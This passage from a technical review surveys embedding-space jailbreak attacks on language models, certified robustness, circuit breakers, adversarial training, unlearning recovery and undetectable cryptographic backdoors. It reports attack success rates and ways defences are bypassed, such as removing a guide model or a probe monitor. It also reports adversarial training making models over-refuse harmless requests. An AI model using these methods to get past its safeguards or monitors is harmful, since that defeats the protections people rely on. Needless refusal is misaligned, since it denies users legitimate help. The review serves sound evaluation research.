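Cryptography rules out any general guarantee for premise 2. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier that no efficient test can tell from a robust one, even though every input has an adversarial example. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of networks, someone who has all the weights but lacks a secret key cannot generate certain adversarial inputs in any reasonable time. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) presents transformers, the type of network behind most language models, built with hidden behaviours that a tester with full access cannot trigger. The proofs depend on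 standard cryptographic assumptions. All three constructions require someone to plant the behaviour on purpose, so they matter most when the evaluator has reason to distrust the developer.

### Certified bounds

An attack produces one bad input, or fails to. A certificate is a proof about every input in a stated set, including all those that nobody tried. If a proof gives a value U for the set that the attack searches, then

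F ≤ S ≤ U,

and the evaluator knows that the truth lies between what the attack found and what the proof allows. The literature can be confusing here, because researchers often measure robustness instead of harm. When Chen and colleagues say that an attack gives an "upper bound" on robustness, they mean that the model is at most that safe, which is a lower bound on harm.

Zhang and colleagues used both certification and attacks to test GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, in embedding space. They asked whether parts of the model would keep drawing most heavily on the same token under any perturbation of up to 0.001 per coordinate. In the second layer, they certified this for 47.9% of cases, while their attack failed to break it in 78.1%. In the roughly 30% of cases between those figures, their attack failed, but they could not rule out that another perturbation would succeed. They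 also tried to certify that the model's next token would stay the same under perturbations of up to 0.002, and succeeded for 20 of 50 prompts. These results are not complete proofs, because they depend partly on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling, with a safety margin. On a version of GPT-2 three times as large, the method took about 45 minutes per example.

These certificates cover small models, and mostly regions so tiny that they contain no text beyond the original prompt. The exception is from Zhang and colleagues, who certified some of BERT-tiny's internal behaviour over a much wider region, built to enclose five paraphrases of a sentence. Unlimited embedding-space attacks can search a large model's whole embedding space but provide no guarantee, and no existing method provides one at that scale.

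Other researchers certify text directly, usually through randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. Chen and colleagues use this to certify safety detectors, models that judge whether a request is harmful. With GPT-4o as the detector, the guarantee covers changes to at most about two tokens on average. With a Llama detector and an attacker limited to changing a padded area at the end of the prompt, the average is 6.4 tokens. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a related method to cut the success rate of gradient-based text attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. Their proof also covers only a limited number of changed tokens, so none of these guarantees applies to an attacker who rewrites the request from scratch.

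A certificate's guarantee also depends on its assumptions being true. The certificate for SmoothLLM, an early defence of this type, assumed that a jailbreak stops working once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because the success rate falls gradually as more characters change, and proposes a probabilistic guarantee instead.

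There is one method that does give a true upper bound over every possible prompt, though not for a bare language model. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a general model with a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain, such as answers to medical questions. The general model proposes a response *y* of *N* tokens. The system releases it only if the general model's probability for *y* is at most 2^(*kN*) times the guide's probability *G(y)*, where *k* is a setting. Otherwise the system tries again, up to *r* times, and then declines. For every prompt *x*, it follows that

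P(*y* | *x*) ≤ *r* · 2^(*kN*) · *G(y)*.

If the general model's probability for *y* is above the threshold, the system rejects *y*. Otherwise, the probability that a single try produces *y* is at most the threshold. Allowing *r* tries multiplies this limit by at most *r*. The bound does not depend on the prompt, because the guide does not receive the prompt, so neither a choice of words nor an optimised vector can raise it. If the guide gives each token of a ten-token response a probability of 0.01, then with *k* = 2 and one try the bound is about 10⁻¹⁴.

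This is the kind of guarantee that an embedding-space attack was supposed to approximate, but it has several limits. The bound covers one exact response at a time. A harmful idea can be worded in a vast number of ways, and Emde and colleagues can't add up the bounds for all of them, so they check a sample of forbidden responses. The method also needs a narrow domain, which a general assistant doesn't have. Finally, the bound applies only to the two models working together, so anyone with the weights can avoid it by removing the guide model.

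### What the score measures and what attackers can change

Even a perfect optimiser would not quite give S, because it minimises the loss on a target response, which is only a proxy for harm. Premise 3 also fails if the vectors supply an answer the model did not have, and ruling that out requires separate experiments.

The score also averages over responses to a single input, but a user can ask the same question many times and keep the best response, or divide a project into questions that each look harmless. Emde and colleagues give the example of an operator who handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response per year. That operator needs the probability of a forbidden response to be about 10⁻⁹ per request, so an average score of 0.01 would be far too high.

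Premise 4 is reasonable for the text-user question but false for the weight-holder question. In the example where a weight is set to 0, S is as low as an evaluator could want, yet changing that one weight restores the knowledge, so even a proven value of S would not be enough for an open-weight release.

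## Results on models trained to refuse

Ordinary text often gets past refusal training, so an attack that is supposed to bound every text prompt should do so easily. On the open-weight models that researchers have tested, an attack with no distance limit nearly always succeeds if the optimiser is good enough. It is less clear how many of the recorded successes were real answers.

### The experiments of Schwinn and colleagues

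Schwinn and colleagues released *Soft Prompt Threats* as a preprint, then changed the requests and the scoring for the version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In both versions, the attack aims to make the model begin its response by agreeing to help.

The preprint reports attacks using 520 harmful requests on several models with 7 billion weights, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. Its measures of success include a strict count and a lenient one. The strict count uses only the response from the first step at which the model gives the agreeable opening. The lenient count uses responses from throughout the optimisation and records a success if any of them passes. In one setting, apparently individual attacks on Llama 2, the strict success rate was 68.5% and the lenient rate was 100%. The conference version leaves out this comparison and reports mostly lenient counts, based on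 20 responses per request.

The lenient count is the right measure of the worst case, because someone who holds the weights can generate 20 responses almost as easily as one. An evaluator who stopped at the first agreeable reply would have recorded nearly a third of these requests as safe. Running the optimiser to the end doesn't solve this, because universal attacks from the last step did worse than those from earlier steps in every setting Schwinn and colleagues tried. Using more vectors helped individual attacks on Llama 2 but cut the success of universal attacks on Vicuna from 87.1% to 71.2%.

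The conference version uses HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that comes with its own judge model. Schwinn and colleagues compared their attack with four text attacks (all figures are percentages of requests):

| Model | Best of three automated text attacks | Hand-built text attack | Individual embedding attack | Universal embedding attack, unseen requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
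| Vicuna | 89.5 | 100 | 100 | not given |
| Mistral | 93.0 | 100 | 100 | not given |
| Llama 2 | 34.5 | 100 | 100 | 91.6 |
| Mistral with circuit breakers | 23.3 | not run | 100 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 0 | not run | 100 | 96.25 |

The automated attacks were GCG, AutoDAN (which evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm) and PAIR (in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt). The hand-built attack needs a template for each model, and its designers had not provided one for the circuit-breaker models.

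Llama 2 is the most informative case because it would have seemed fairly resistant if only the automated attacks had been used, but the hand-built attack and the embedding-space attack both broke it on every request. The Mistral result adds little, because the model listed is the base version, which never had refusal training. Individual embedding-space attacks also succeeded on every request for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. They took a little over a second per request on average, while the text attacks took between 213 and 2,216 seconds.

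The universal attacks are better evidence that the vectors switch off refusal in general. On the half of the requests held back for testing, they did slightly better than brief fine-tuning. However, these unseen requests came from the same collection as the ones used for optimisation, so the two sets were probably similar. In another test, Llama 2 under a universal attack wrote 200 text jailbreaks for each unseen request. The jailbreaks succeeded for 43.6% of these requests. Without the attack, the same model generally declined to write any.

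### Refusal phrases, judges and wrong answers

In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained no refusal phrase, such as "Sorry" or "I can't assist". They acknowledge that this method can misclassify responses in both directions, since a harmful answer may include an apology, and a harmless or nonsensical answer may not. The second error is a particular worry here because an attack that overfits its target can make a model produce nonsense, which rarely includes a refusal phrase.

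*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an idea of the error rate when refusal phrases are used to identify jailbreaks. Three experts labelled 100 responses, about half of them jailbreaks. Checking for refusal phrases matched the experts' majority verdict about 80% of the time and misclassified 23% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks.

Judge models at least read the response, but they also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that a dedicated classifier caught 97% of harmful responses, but about one in six of those it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose language models used as judges missed 35% to 94% of the harmful responses, so the same attack could look strong or weak depending on the judge.

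False alarms matter more when any one of 20 responses can count as a success. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰.

This is 18% for *q* = 0.01 and 64% for *q* = 0.05. Responses from nearby steps of the same attack resemble each other, so the errors are not independent and the true inflation is probably smaller.

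*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), on which Schwinn also worked, found that success rates for text attacks were heavily inflated. Human readers rated as harmless 5,205 of 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had scored as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for the two groups.) Some of the responses came from an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. This is weaker evidence against those judges than it seems, because one automated judge had already scored every response in the set as harmful, so the set consists largely of hard cases.

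The audit did not include embedding-space attacks, and there is little evidence on how accurately judges grade the responses they produce. Schwinn and Geisler found one mistake in their sample of responses that the judge had graded as harmful. They also read 20 that it had graded as harmless, and three of those were harmful. They conclude that the judge's mistakes probably did not inflate their success rate. This conclusion is reasonable for the typical response but weaker for the claim of 100% success. A random sample of flagged responses would include very few from requests with only one flagged response out of 20, and those are the requests where a false alarm would change the result.

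Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and even a perfect judge of harmfulness would not establish that. They measured perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the text well. Responses under attack had lower perplexity than ordinary responses, so they are unlikely to be random babble, but repetitive text can also have low perplexity. A toxicity classifier gave significantly higher scores under attack for Llama 2 and Mistral, but not for Vicuna. These experiments are strong evidence that the attack can stop a model from refusing, but much weaker evidence that the model then gives useful help.

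### The dispute over circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues designed circuit breakers to work regardless of the input, so an embedding-space attack was a natural test. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, they fine-tune a model on two sets of text. On harmful responses, the training penalty is

max(0, cos(*a*, *a′*)),

where *a* is the original model's internal activation and *a′* is the new model's. The penalty is zero once the two activations are at right angles. On ordinary text, the penalty is the distance between *a* and *a′*, which keeps the model's other behaviour roughly the same. A model that starts on a harmful answer should then lose the thread and produce gibberish or a refusal, however the attacker got it to start.

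In the first tests, the success rate of the embedding-space attack fell from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3, while capability scores fell by less than 1%. Schwinn and Geisler then reached a 100% success rate on both models by improving the optimisation and counting a request as a success if any of 20 responses succeeded.

In the original results, some text attacks already succeeded more often than the embedding-space attack. On Mistral with circuit breakers, PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests and the embedding-space attack on 15.7%. On a Mistral model trained against GCG, another text attack reached 68.7% and the embedding-space attack 46.3%. AutoDAN was slightly ahead even on ordinary Mistral. An attack that can choose any vectors should do at least as well as one that can choose only words, so the optimiser was clearly not finding the best available vectors.

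But on Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the embedding-space attack beat every text attack, so the comparison gave no sign of a weak optimiser. Its 9.6% success rate was still far below the 51.7% that Schwinn and Geisler reached by improving only the optimiser and starting point. Comparison with text attacks can therefore reveal a weak optimiser but can't rule one out. Schwinn and Geisler suggest using unlimited embedding-space attacks as a sanity check, and advise caution about any claim of high robustness against them.

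These results are consistent with the claim that circuit breakers help against text attacks. Zou and colleagues call the embedding-space attack "unrealistically strong" for language models, and Schwinn and Geisler agree for closed models. In the table above, the automated text attacks rarely got past circuit breakers, though Schwinn and Geisler mention that outside testers were already finding hand-written jailbreaks that worked. The defence made almost no difference against someone with the weights. The average embedding-space attack took 1.3 or 1.4 seconds on the circuit-breaker models and 1.1 or 1.2 seconds on the others.

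Zou and colleagues report two more defences against continuous attacks that deserve the same caution. One is a probe, a small classifier that monitors the model's activations as it generates a response and stops the response if they look harmful. The better of two probes held the embedding-space attack to a success rate of 13.0% on Mistral and 12.2% on Llama 3. But they point out that the attack did not try to fool the probe. Anyone running an open-weight model could also leave the probe out.

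The other defence puts circuit breakers in a model that accepts images. Images matter here because they reach the model as nearly continuous numbers and an ordinary user can upload one. Circuit breakers reduced compliance under a gradient-based image attack by 84%. Schwinn and Geisler did not retest this result, so it may not hold against a better optimiser.

### Training a model on embedding-space attacks

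The containment argument can also be run in reverse. If a model learns to refuse throughout a region of embedding space, it should also refuse every text prompt in that region. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this in 2024 with continuous adversarial training. For each harmful request, a short attack first looks for a small perturbation δ that makes a harmful response likely. The training then changes the weights to lower

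ln p(harmful response | *e* + δ) − ln p(refusal | *e* + δ) − ln p(good answer | ordinary request),

where *e* is the embedded request. The first two terms teach the model to refuse under attack, and the last discourages it from refusing everything.

The method protected substantially against GCG but less consistently against PAIR. On Mistral, GCG's success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, while PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-mini, GCG's rate fell from 25% to 5%, while PAIR's stayed at 40%. A second version of the training brought both rates to 0% on Phi-3-mini. The tests used only 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and a true success rate of about 7% could still produce no successes.

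The perturbations seem to be responsible for the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the second version without them, GCG's success rate changed by only one request on each of two models. Across variants of one model, they found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss of continuous attacks and the loss of GCG. But judging by their *p*-value of 0.0075, they probably compared only four variants.

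An unlimited embedding-space attack still broke every model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained. They see this as reassuring, because it suggests that the training had not simply masked the gradient. But the attack succeeded as often on the trained models as on the originals, even where the trained models were far more resistant to text attacks. For refusal, then, a 100% success rate in embedding space is compatible with almost any success rate in text.

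The training also made Phi-3-mini refuse more harmless requests. The share it answered fell from 97.5% to 65% on a set of prompts, such as "Tell me a story", that imitated the commanding style of the harmful training requests. When the researchers chatted with their models, some refused a command but complied when the same request was phrased as a polite question, so the models had partly learned to refuse a grammatical style.

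Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, went further inside the model. Their attack also perturbs the activations at four layers, on the theory that a model represents more abstract concepts there than in its input. On Llama 3, they compared ordinary extra refusal training with refusal training under both embedding and activation attacks:

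| Attack | Original model (%) | Extra refusal training (%) | With both kinds of perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Starting the model's reply for it | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |

Much of the improvement against GCG came from the extra refusal training alone, but that training raised PAIR's success rate, and only the perturbations brought that rate below its original level. Sheshadri and colleagues read some of the responses and estimate that, in some cases, most of the "successes" were false alarms, so the true rates may be lower still. But they also found prompts by hand that got past their best model.

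### Text attacks that still work

Later studies confirm both the protection and the gap. Fu and Wang applied continuous adversarial training to six models in 2026 and ran six text attacks on each. The success rate fell in 35 of the 36 combinations, although it rarely reached zero. The table gives two of the attacks. It also gives the win rate, which is how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to ordinary questions over those of an older OpenAI model:

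| Model | GCG, before → after (%) | PAIR, before → after (%) | Win rate, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

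Some of these improvements look less impressive alongside the win rates. Mistral became much harder to attack but much worse at answering ordinary questions, and a model that answers badly or refuses too often will look safe on a jailbreak test. Qwen kept most of its usefulness but remained the second most vulnerable model to GCG. Also regularising the embedding matrix during training raised Vicuna's win rate to 65.1% but weakened its protection somewhat, and it lowered Llama 3.1's win rate to 29.7%.

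These success rates are also averages over five tries per prompt, so a persistent attacker would do better. If the tries were independent, a 20% chance per try would give a 67% chance of at least one success in five. But some prompts probably work nearly every time and others almost never, so the increase would be smaller.

Fu and Wang's theorem, which links larger training perturbations to better protection, says little about the gap. It concerns a simplified transformer that learns to predict numbers from *N* examples in its prompt, while an attacker shifts *M* of the examples by up to ρ each. Up to constants, the bound on the error is

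(1 + *M*ρ²/*N*²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + 1,

where ε is the size of the training perturbations and the σ's measure how much the embedding matrix stretches inputs in each direction. A larger ε lowers the first term if the σ's stay the same, but training can change them, and the final constant never shrinks. The attacker in the theorem also makes bounded numerical changes, which are quite unlike rewriting a request in different words.

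Trained models still fail when a request is reworded. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that such a model may refuse a complicated optimised string but comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it. They distinguish two ways the training can fall short: it may miss the worst perturbation near a training prompt, or its prompts may not cover the ways people phrase things. They argue that earlier work concentrated on the first and neglected the second. A small ball around an English request does not contain the same request in Swahili. Removing the distance limit puts many more prompts within range in principle, but a short attack explores only a little of that space.

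They address this with a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful response to prompts that might have produced it. They generate 1,000 prompts for each training request, keep the 16 most effective, and run continuous adversarial training on those. They report considerably better resistance than earlier methods on Llama 3 and a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. They also prove that the risk measured on generated prompts differs from the risk on real ones by at most 2*Bd*, where *B* is the largest possible loss and *d* is the average mismatch between generated and real prompts. However, *d* is hard to measure, especially for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

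Other researchers also blame poor coverage. *MixAT* combines continuous attacks with text attacks during training, and reports that this generalises better than either alone. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that latent adversarial training covers too narrow a range of harmful behaviour, and proposes eliciting varied harmful responses without choosing a target for each.

Fu and Wang, like Hu and colleagues, tested chat models with 2 to 14 billion weights. None of these models reasons at length before answering, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models. A reasoning model could begin with the agreeable opening, reconsider during its reasoning and still refuse, so making the opening likely may be a worse substitute for eliciting the harmful answer. The reasoning tokens are also discrete and block the gradient from the final answer, which would make it harder for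 a developer to train against the attack.

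## Telling a revealed capability from a supplied one

Experiments on refusal mostly test whether a model will answer. When an experiment instead tests what information a model has stored, the optimised vectors may carry the answers into the model, much as a French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies the translations. A high score would then measure the information the attacker added.

The possibility that an attack supplied the answer makes a success harder to interpret, but it doesn't make a failure less convincing. Supplied knowledge raises the score, so the score can still serve as an upper bound. But the bound is useless if it is high for every model, including models trained on no biology.

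### How much a vector can carry

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how many output tokens an attacker can dictate by changing a few input vectors. Each trial used a random context and a random string of target tokens. Fort optimised the vectors for up to 300 steps and counted a success if the model's most likely continuation was exactly the target. Because the targets were random, they could not have come from any model's training, so the vectors must have supplied them.

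The longest target that succeeded half the time followed a simple rule:

t = κ · *f* · *a* / *n*.

Here *a* is the number of input positions under attack, *f* is the fraction of each vector's numbers that the attacker may change, and *n* is the number of different contexts, each with its own target, in which the same vectors must work. The constant κ depends on the model. For Pythia, a family of small open models built for research, it was about 24 in the version with 70 million weights and 128 in the version with 1.4 billion. An attacker could therefore dictate about 128 random tokens by changing a single vector in the larger model.

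The same result can be expressed in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. A vector in the 1.4-billion-weight model has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits, so picking 128 tokens takes about 2,000. The attacker needs about 16 bits of input to control one bit of output. For the other Pythia models, Fort found between 15 and 25 bits of input per bit of output.

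A text token carries much less information than an embedding vector. In the smallest Pythia model, a greedy search needed about eight input tokens to determine one output token, while one optimised vector determined 24. Per bit of input, the two methods were equally effective to within a factor of two, so vectors seem to be stronger mainly because each one holds more bits.

Larger models can reproduce far more text from a single vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised one vector per text until a frozen model could predict 99% of the text's tokens, given the correct tokens before each one. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens of a published book this way. It did equally well on fan fiction that appeared online after the model's release, so it was not recalling text from its training. With random words, it still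 reproduced 792 tokens.

The difference between 1,568 and 792 shows how a vector and a model share the work. Kuratov and colleagues measure a vector's contribution by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the text:

information gain = H(text) − H(text, given the vector),

where H is the number of bits that the model needs to encode the text. The gain was about 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words. The vector supplied nearly the same amount both times. The model's knowledge of English supplied the rest, which is why the book passages could be twice as long.

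These are large numbers compared with the size of a multiple-choice answer key. An answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so the key to all 1,273 public WMDP-Bio questions takes 2,546 bits, which in principle would easily fit into one vector. Kuratov and colleagues tested recital, which is a different task from finding the right letter for each question, so their results don't show that one vector could produce a perfect score. But an evaluator can't rule this out just because the soft prompt was short.

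### What a soft prompt cannot teach a frozen model

Embeddings with enough room to store the answers can't necessarily teach a model a skill. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) explain why in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* by analyzing attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer. At each position, an attention layer assigns weights to the positions available to it. These weights add up to 1, and the layer's output is the weighted average of the information from those positions.

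Suppose that the word "bake" in a recipe gives 60% of its attention to "bread" and 30% to "oven". If a soft-prompt vector in front of the recipe takes half of the attention, these shares fall to 30% and 15%, but "bread" still gets twice as much as "oven". No choice of vector can reverse the order. The layer's new output is

new output = *s* · **v** + (1 − *s*) · old output,

where *s* is the share that the soft prompt takes and **v** is a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the recipe. The soft prompt can only push the output in one direction, by an amount that varies with the content. Fine-tuning can change the weights that determine the shares, and so can make "bake" look at "oven" first.

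Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on tiny transformers that manipulate lists of digits. They used prefix-tuning, which adds optimised vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. Prefix-tuning can do everything a soft prompt can and more, so a soft prompt can't teach a skill that prefix-tuning can't.

| What the model had learned | New task | Accuracy with a prefix |
|---|---|---|
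| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | 0% |
| Four tasks, with no sign of which to do | Any one of the four | 90–98% |
| The same four tasks | Sorting upwards, then adding 1 | 93% |
| The same four tasks | Counting how often each digit occurs | 1% |

Full fine-tuning taught the first model to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. In a similar model, LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights, reached 92% on counting with exactly as many trainable parameters as a prefix that scored 0%, so a shortage of parameters didn't cause the counting failure. Prefixes could select a skill the model already had or combine two, but they couldn't create a new one. Petrov and colleagues conclude that if prefix-tuning fails at a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task needs.

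This would help evaluators, because a successful attack would reveal a capability the model already had, and a failed one would also be informative. But the theory's exact result covers only a single attention layer, and a soft prompt can change the attention in later layers. The proof also doesn't cover soft prompts placed after the request, which is where Schwinn and colleagues put theirs. Finally, results on lists of digits may not carry over to a subject like virology.

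Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute the explanation for large models. They found that prefixes substantially change attention patterns in deep language models but still perform worse than LoRA. They attribute this to the share *s* instead. A long prefix takes so much attention that too little is left for the request, while a short prefix in front of a long request has hardly any influence. If they are right, the wrong length alone can make a soft prompt fail on a skill that the model has.

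Other theoretical work also finds limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves, under some assumptions, that no soft prompt, however long, can make a one-layer transformer memorise certain pairs of examples, because the two examples share a token. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of separate items a transformer can memorise from a soft prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length and has a ceiling. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks the model is facing. On this view, some tasks are beyond even the best prompt and require a change to the weights.

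### Transformers that a prompt can make do anything

Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function, given the right prefix. *Ask, and it shall be given* goes further and proves that a single fixed-size transformer can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt.

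In both cases, the weights could be ones that no training run would produce. Hsu and Lai (2026) remove this objection in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* by using random weights. Their untrained model has only one attention layer, but a suitable soft prompt makes it approximate any function that doesn't change too abruptly.

The construction is easy to follow. Each of the *n* soft-prompt vectors stores one example, consisting of an input *xᵢ* and its answer *yᵢ*. For a new input *x*, the attention layer computes a weighted average of the stored answers,

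[*w₁y₁* + … + *wₙyₙ*] / [*w₁* + … + *wₙ*], with *wᵢ* = exp(−‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖² / 2*h*²),

where *h* sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Say one vector stores "a 500-gram loaf bakes for 30 minutes" and another stores "a 1,000-gram loaf bakes for 50 minutes". Asked about a 750-gram loaf, the model gives the two examples equal weight and outputs 40 minutes. It has never been trained on anything, so all of its apparent knowledge of baking came from the prompt.

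Petrov and colleagues explained in a 2023 paper why results of this sort are compatible with the failure to learn sorting. The paper includes their own universality result, in which a single vector makes a specially built transformer give any chosen response to each possible input token. The vector works as a lookup table, so the model only has to find the right entry, which requires no new way of relating the parts of the input to each other. In Hsu and Lai's model, the input is a single position, so it has no parts to relate.

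Sorting downwards requires comparing parts of the input. A lookup table could replace the comparison only by listing every case, and there are over a billion different sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7. Hsu and Lai's smoother kind of table must also grow quickly to become more accurate, especially when the function has many variables. For a typical well-behaved function of *d* variables, the error falls roughly as *n* to the power −2/(2 + *d*), where *n* is the number of vectors. Halving the error takes about three times as many vectors if *d* is 1, but 64 times as many if *d* is 10. The vectors must also get longer as *n* grows.

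Supplied answers are therefore most plausible when the test is a short, fixed list of questions, as many benchmarks are. They are much less plausible for open-ended work, where the number of possible inputs is enormous and a correct response depends on details the attacker hasn't seen.

### Recovering Harry Potter from an unlearned model

Schwinn and colleagues tested whether an attack could recover knowledge from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers, and counted a response as correct if it contained the right keyword. The preprint gives these results:

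| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, one response | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one response | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 sampled responses, no attack | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best attack, final layer only | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, best attack, all layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, attack combined with sampling | 38.2% |

The attack appeared to recover nearly everything that unlearning had removed. It can't have recovered more than the original model knew, even though its score with added samples, 38.2%, is higher than the original model's 34.5%. The original model had one chance at each question, while the 38.2% counts a question as answered if any of a large number of responses contains the keyword. A model with a 2% chance of giving the right answer on each independent try has an 87% chance of giving it at least once in 100 tries.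 The original model would presumably have scored well above 34.5% with as many tries, but Schwinn and colleagues don't report that comparison. The two scores also differ by just two questions, 21 against 19.

The 30.9% also comes from many tries. The attack ran for 100 steps, and the testers collected a response at every step. They also read out responses from the model's intermediate layers, by applying to each layer the final step that turns activations into tokens. With 32 layers, this gives up to 3,200 candidate answers per question, though the first 16 layers contributed nothing. A text user never sees the intermediate layers, so the 25.5% is a better guide to what the model would write.

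Choosing the best of many responses supplies information, because whoever chooses has the answer key. Picking one response out of 100 can supply up to 6.6 bits, and a four-option question needs only two, so a model that guessed letters at random would get nearly full marks if only its best guess out of 100 counted. The Harry Potter questions are much safer, because a model is unlikely to produce "Hogsmeade" or "Aragog" by luck, even in thousands of tries.

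The vectors are also unlikely to have supplied these names. The target openings left out the answers, so the optimiser had no access to them. One vector did at least as well as 20, and universal attacks beat individual ones, whereas vectors that supplied answers should do better when there are more of them and when each set serves a single question. When Schwinn and colleagues optimised a universal attack on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, it got 28.6% of those right.

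It is therefore fairly clear that the unlearned model had kept some of its knowledge of the books. It is less clear how much the vectors helped to find it, since sampling alone reached 27.8%. The vectors did make correct answers more common. On average, 3.6% of sampled responses were correct, compared with 9.7% of responses where the attack had triggered the target opening. But some of that increase may come from the opening itself. The testers let the model continue from it, and a model that has just written "Harry's godfather is none other than" is very likely to produce a name next. Supplying the same openings as plain text, without the vectors, would have shown how much of the increase came from the openings.

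The sampling result is arguably more worrying for someone evaluating an unlearned model, because anyone with a text interface can ask the same question 100 times. However, they may not be able to choose the sampling settings, and the 27.8% result required a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The testers had also picked the best of five temperatures using the same questions. At the lowest temperature, 100 samples got only 7.3%.

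In a similar experiment, Schwinn and colleagues taught Llama 2 the invented facts in TOFU, then used two unlearning methods to remove 1% of them. They scored responses with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks raised the score from 0.28 to as much as 0.53 for one method and from 0.26 to 0.54 for the other. The score reached 0.52 on questions the attack had not been optimised on.

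These gains are harder to interpret than the Harry Potter ones, because a fluent sentence can share many words with the correct answer and still get the fact wrong. But TOFU would allow a good control because its facts are invented, so a Llama 2 model that wasn't trained on them has no knowledge of them to recover. If the same attack also raised that model's score to 0.5, the improvement would have to come from something else.

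### Conditional distance

Instead of asking only whether a soft prompt succeeds, *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* asks how long it has to be. Nordby's idea is that a behaviour which takes one vector to bring out is natural to the model, while a behaviour that takes hundreds is remote. He defines the conditional distance as

C(M, D, T) = min { *n* : L(M, D, *n*) ≤ T }.

In words, C is the smallest number of vectors *n* for which model M reaches a loss of T or lower on task data D. If there is no obvious value for T, one can look instead for the point of saturation, where another vector no longer improves the loss by more than a small amount ε:

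S(M, D) = min { *n* : L(M, D, *n*) − L(M, D, *n* + 1) ≤ ε }.

(The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, which would make the condition true whenever the loss falls.)

The table gives the losses for the smallest model (70 million weights) on three of the tasks. In the pathfinding task, the model writes out the moves from one point to another on a small grid with obstacles.

| Vectors | Repeating one token | Pathfinding | Predicting chess moves |
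|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.15 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.76 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 0.68 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| 256 | not run | not run | 1.01 |
| 512 | not run | not run | 0.994 |
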